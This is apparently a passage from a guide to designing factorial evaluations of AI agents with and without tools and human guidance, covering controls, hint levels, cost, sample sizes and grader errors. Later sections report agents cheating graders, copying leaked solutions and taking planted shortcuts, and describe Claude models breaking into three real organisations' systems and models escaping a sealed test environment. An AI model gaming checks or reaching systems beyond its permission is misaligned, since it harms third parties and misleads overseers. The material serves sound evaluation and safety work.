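Statisticians call this a factorial design, and researchers have already used it to test agents. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) studies agents that translate mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers tested the agents with all eight combinations of a specialised translation model, feedback from the Lean compiler and a search tool, to measure how the tools affect each other.

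Suppose a test of tools and guidance gave these success rates, which are invented:

| | Raw shell | Structured tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Guided | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Gain from guidance | 20 points | 10 points | |

If the two gains added up, the agent with both kinds of help would succeed 75% of the time. It succeeds 65% of the time, so the two kinds of help partly overlap. In the database migration, for example, either a tested copy function or a warning from an engineer could prevent the swapped dates, so an agent that has one gains little from the other.

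Most of this overlap is to be expected, though, because guidance can't prevent a failure that tools have already prevented. The raw-shell agent fails 70% of the time. Tools alone reduce that to 45%, and guidance alone reduces it to 50%. If the two effects were independent, the failure rate with both would be 0.70 × 45/70 × 50/70, or 32%, and the success rate would be 68%. Only the remaining three points of the shortfall would need another explanation.

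Researchers who ran only the first and last arms would find a gain of 35 points. They could attribute either 25 or 15 of those points to the tools, depending on which kind of help they assumed was added first.

### Keeping the arms comparable

The agents with structured tools should also keep the raw shell. Otherwise they lose the ability to run other commands, and the test measures that loss together with the benefit of the tools. Engineers should finish the tools before they see the test tasks, or they may build the answers into the tools.

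All arms need the same basic instructions. Bouchari and colleagues gave their agents a common prompt that defined the role and the task, whichever harness they used. Guided agents also get extra text, which can change what an agent does even if it contains no advice. In *The Default Trap*, Li and colleagues replaced the instruction about which record to look up first with a reminder that favoured neither record. On airline tasks, this neutral version still made one model choose a particular record 26.7 percentage points more often than no guidance did (interval 8 to 47 points). A small extra arm with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from the advice.

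"Guided" also has to mean one thing. A test of both written plans and live help needs six arms.

The budget should be in tokens or money. One call to a structured tool may do the work of ten shell commands, so an equal number of actions would favour the agents with tools. Unequal action limits are no better. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) warns that its results with 15 and 25 actions aren't directly comparable, and relies mainly on comparisons within the same limit.

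### Matching the second chance

A person who steps in after an agent has gone wrong gives it both information and another try. In the invented example, guidance raises the raw-shell agent's success rate from 30% to 50%. Two unguided attempts with an independent 30% chance each would succeed at least once 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), so the second try alone could explain the whole gain. But if the agent fails the same tasks every time, a second unguided attempt adds nothing, and the whole gain comes from the guidance. Researchers have to run the extra unguided attempts to learn how much of the gain comes from the second try.

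The extra attempts should use as many tokens in total as the guided runs did. They should also give the agent the same information about its failure that the guided agent received, since a helper who says "that's wrong" tells the agent it failed, even without hinting at a fix. One set of control runs could therefore start afresh, and another could continue after an automatic message that the task isn't finished. The gap between the second set and the guided runs is the best estimate of what the person's knowledge added.

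Without such controls, even a useless helper can look effective. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, measures a rescue rate, the share of tasks the agent failed alone that succeed once a person takes part. If an agent's failures were random and it had a 30% chance of success on each new attempt, a helper who said nothing would have a rescue rate of 30%.

A rescue rate also leaves out tasks that the agent would have solved alone but failed with help. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* recommends reporting gains and losses task by task. On 40 tasks, a net gain of 15 percentage points is six tasks, but the agent could have gained six and lost none, or gained 14 and lost eight. In the second case, the company should find out on which tasks the help makes the agent fail before using it everywhere.

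### Recording what the person supplies

Human help can range from saying "check your work" to typing the solution. Researchers can limit this variation by fixing levels of help in advance, so that every agent tested at a given level gets the same kinds of information. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a benchmark of 1,507 known weaknesses in open-source software. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the code. The next levels add a description of the weakness, then the place where the program crashes, and finally the developers' fix.

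A live helper can't follow a script so closely, but can label each hint. For the migration, the levels might be:

| Level | What the hint contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No knowledge of the task | "Check your work before you finish" |
| 1 | Where to look | "Look at the dates in the orders table" |
| 2 | The missing fact | "The orders table puts the day first" |
| 3 | The finished step | The engineer writes the conversion code |

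A run that needed a level 3 hint shows that the person could do the step, so it shouldn't count as a success for the agent. Researchers can also report the success rate without hints above level 1. If the 65% in the invented example fell to 57%, 8 of the 10 points gained from guidance would have depended on someone who knew the missing fact.

The log should record every intervention, with its time, the event that prompted it, the exact words or change, the level, and how many minutes it took. If the helper makes a repair in one guided run, such as opening a firewall, the researchers should make the same repair in all four arms and repeat the affected runs, because an engineer could have made it before the test.

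The helper's skill affects the result too. In *From Tasks to Turns* (2026), simulated helpers guided agents through command-line tasks. Result quality was 81% with expert-style guidance and 71% with ordinary-style guidance. The expert-style messages contained new information about twice as often (15.7% vs. 7.6%). Real experts might give a larger or smaller advantage.

A helper's prior knowledge of the solution matters as much as their general skill. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi et al., 2026), the security expert who prepared the task list had first solved the scenarios by hand. The helper in AutoPenBench also knew the weaknesses beforehand. Nobody should help with the same task in two arms of the test, since they would know more the second time.

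### Human time and cost per success

*HAS-Bench* reports the share of steps that people contributed, which shows how involved they were but not how much time they spent. A step can take ten seconds or an hour, and a helper may watch for 30 minutes before saying anything. The log should therefore include time spent watching and checking. Breaking the time down by activity helps a company see which work it would need to staff. In *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025), 80% of the human time went into the coding stage and 5% into validation.

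*MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for materials science, separates one-time human work from work that recurs in every run:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap is the time people spend on lasting improvements, such as turning a correction into reusable instructions. H_run is the supervision that each new run still needs. If engineers spend 40 hours building the migration tools, that work adds an hour of human time per task when spread over 40 tasks, and less than a minute per task over 4,000.

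Suppose, to continue the invented example, that a run costs $4 with the raw shell and $3 with the tools. Guidance takes 20 minutes of a person's time, at $60 an hour. Leaving out the cost of building the tools, the cost per success is:

| Arm | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell, unguided | 30% | $4 | $13 |
| Tools, unguided | 55% | $3 | $5 |
| Raw shell, guided | 50% | $24 | $48 |
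| Tools, guided | 65% | $23 | $35 |

The arm with the most successes costs more than six times as much per success as the agent with tools alone. Adding human guidance to that agent costs another $2,000 per 100 tasks and brings ten more successes, or $200 for each one. That would be cheap for work on a live customer database but far too expensive for a weekly report. If the person helped only with the 45 tasks the agent failed alone, and still rescued ten, each extra success would cost $90, but someone would first have to identify the failed runs.

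A fair test also needs to count all the tokens used, including those used by a simulated helper. In one comparison in *From Tasks to Turns*, the agent used 19,530 tokens and the simulated helper used another 14,630. The total was 103.7% more than without help. Counting only the agent's tokens would have put the increase at about 16%.

### How many tasks a test needs

The four arms should all attempt the same tasks, so that researchers can subtract one arm's result from another's on each task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison because it removes much of the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If the average difference is d, its standard deviation across tasks is s, and there are n tasks, the 95% confidence interval is

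d ± 1.96 × s / √n

With 40 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.45, the interval extends about 14 percentage points either way. The 25-point gain from tools in the invented example could be from 11 to 39 points. The 10-point gain from guiding an agent that already has tools could be from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 24. The test would need about 310 tasks to shrink the interval to 5 points either way.

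Few security benchmarks are that large. Of the seven that *CyberGym* lists, three have 40 tasks each, and only CyberGym itself has more than 200.

Repeating each task helps, but only up to a point. Miller works through a case in which task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, and the two agents' chances of success on each task have a correlation of 0.5. Applying his formula to a paired comparison gives these figures:

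| Runs per task in each arm | Standard deviation of the differences | Interval with 40 tasks | Tasks needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | ±21 points | 683 |
| 4 | 0.44 | ±14 points | 299 |
| 10 | 0.38 | ±12 points | 222 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | ±10 points | 171 |

The standard deviation of 0.45 therefore corresponds to three or four runs per task. Going from one run to four narrows the interval by a third, but it would stay at 10 points even with unlimited runs, because 40 tasks are a small sample of the tasks the agent might face.

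The overlap between tools and guidance is harder to measure than either gain, because it is a difference between two differences. If those two differences vary independently, the standard deviation of the overlap is 0.64, and the interval with 40 tasks is about 20 points either way. That is too few tasks to reliably detect an overlap of 10 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 320. The same calculation applies to testing whether the gain from tools has shrunk, say from 25 points with an older model to 15 with a newer one.

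The tasks also have to be reasonably independent. Miller's example is a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating questions about the same passage as a group made the margin of error three times as large. Forty security tasks on four simulated networks have the same problem, since a tool that works on one task may work on all ten tasks on that network.

Repeated runs of the same task also form a group. In the invented example, treating four runs of each of 40 tasks as 160 independent results would give an interval of about 10 points for the gain from tools, but the correct interval is 14 points. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a recent analysis found that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

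Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison, including any a researcher might prefer to leave out. Naming the main comparison before the test also helps.

Researchers can check the whole procedure by running one arm twice and comparing the two runs. The true difference is zero, so if the method finds a gap, something other than the help is affecting the results. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses a null test of this kind.

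To claim that stronger models no longer need help, researchers should decide beforehand how small a gap would be unimportant, such as 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough. With 40 tasks and an interval of 14 points either way, no result could meet this standard because the interval is too wide to fit.

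### Threats to validity

More tasks reduce random error, but they don't correct a score that is wrong in the same direction every time.

**Best-run reporting.** Suppose researchers ran each task in the invented example three times and counted only the best run. If the runs were independent, the raw-shell agent would succeed on 66% of tasks alone and 88% with guidance, and the agent with tools would succeed on 91% alone and 96% with guidance. The gain from guidance would rise from 20 to 22 points for the raw-shell agent but fall from 10 to 5 for the agent with tools, because both of its success rates would be close to the maximum. Reporting every run, together with pass^k, would avoid this distortion.

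**Model judges.** Suppose a language model grading the runs accepts 90% of real successes and 20% of failures. True success rates of 30% and 55% would appear as 41% and 58.5%, shrinking the gap from 25 points to 17.5. A judge can also create a false gap. If guided agents write more convincing reports, and the judge accepts 30% of their failures instead of 20%, two arms that each succeed half the time will appear five points apart. People should therefore check a random sample from every arm, without knowing which arm each run came from. Lohrasbi et al. used five model votes to diagnose each failed run, and their results mark ties and incomplete panels, which a single label would hide.

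An agent can use its own task list to organise its work, as in the tests by Mamun and colleagues, but researchers should score the agent against milestones that they fix in advance and keep the same for every arm of the test.

**Leaked solutions and shortcuts.** *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 records of agent runs. On one science benchmark, 67% of the successful runs had an inflated score, mostly because the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Answers that closely matched the source averaged 0.85 out of 1, and the rest averaged 0.40. Most other benchmarks in the audit had much lower rates, and five had no confirmed cases. In a hand-checked sample, the audit's judge caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

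Leaked answers can distort the comparison between arms as well as the scores. An agent with a search tool may find a published answer that an agent without the tool can't reach, and the leak will look like a benefit of the tool.

Many automatic graders also accept work that doesn't solve the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes three models that tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks by cheating, without access to the grading code. They succeeded on 409 (22%). Shao and colleagues found a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. Graders can also reject correct solutions, as an audit cited in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found.

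Instructions don't stop agents from taking shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and a judge found that seven agents took them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In a four-arm test, a person watching the guided runs may stop the agent from cheating, while unguided agents get credit for the same shortcuts. This would make guidance look less useful than it is, so researchers should count successes that broke the rules separately in every arm.

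A low token limit is likely to stop raw-shell runs first, because the agent has to write every command and read long outputs. Part of the measured gain from tools would then come from the limit. Researchers can show this by reporting success at several token limits and the share of runs in each arm that hit them.

**Faulty environments.** A crashed server or an unsolvable task lowers the score of whichever arm gets it. Before seeing the results, the researchers should decide which faults justify excluding a run, and they should apply the same rule to every arm. Someone should also confirm that each task has a solution.

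### Security tests that reached real systems

A faulty environment can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security puzzles in which Claude models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left an internet connection open without either company knowing. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, and the first two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusion.

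Anthropic found these incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A pilot of a few hundred runs would probably have found none. The search also missed a set of transcripts, and in September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

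In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than of the model's alignment. It later withdrew much of that explanation. The models had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic concluded that they had interpreted it in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for using them to replace isolation.

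In the fourth incident, the agent accidentally put its target out of reach, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It tried and failed eight times to exit, then looked for other ways to finish the task. A working way to give up might have prevented this. Checking beforehand that the task was solvable wouldn't have, because it became impossible only after the agent started.

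Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions for the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Correct settings may not be enough to contain a model, because OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown weakness.

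Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, which would make "You do not have internet access" false. A monitor should check both network traffic and the model's reasoning during each run, and end the run if the agent goes outside the permitted systems. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated.

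These precautions also keep the comparison fair. An agent that spends hours on a real company's systems isn't doing the task being scored, and an agent with an open connection may get information that agents in the other arms don't have.

### Reporting checklist

A report on such a test should include:

- the model's exact version, the date, the harness, the prompts and the full list of tools in each arm
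- the success rate in all four arms, with the number of tasks and the number of runs per task
- the paired gains and losses, with 95% intervals that account for related tasks and repeated runs
- pass@k and pass^k for the same k in every arm
- the results of the extra unguided attempts and the neutral-text runs
- every intervention, with its hint level and the minutes it took
- the helpers' experience, and whether they already knew the solutions
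- the cost per success, with one-time work separate from work in each run
- the token limit, and how many runs in each arm reached it
- how people checked the grader, and how often it was wrong in each arm
- original and corrected scores side by side, with the rule for each correction
- successes that used leaked answers or broke the rules
- excluded runs, and the reasons for excluding them
- who verified the isolation, when they did it, and what would have stopped a run that got out
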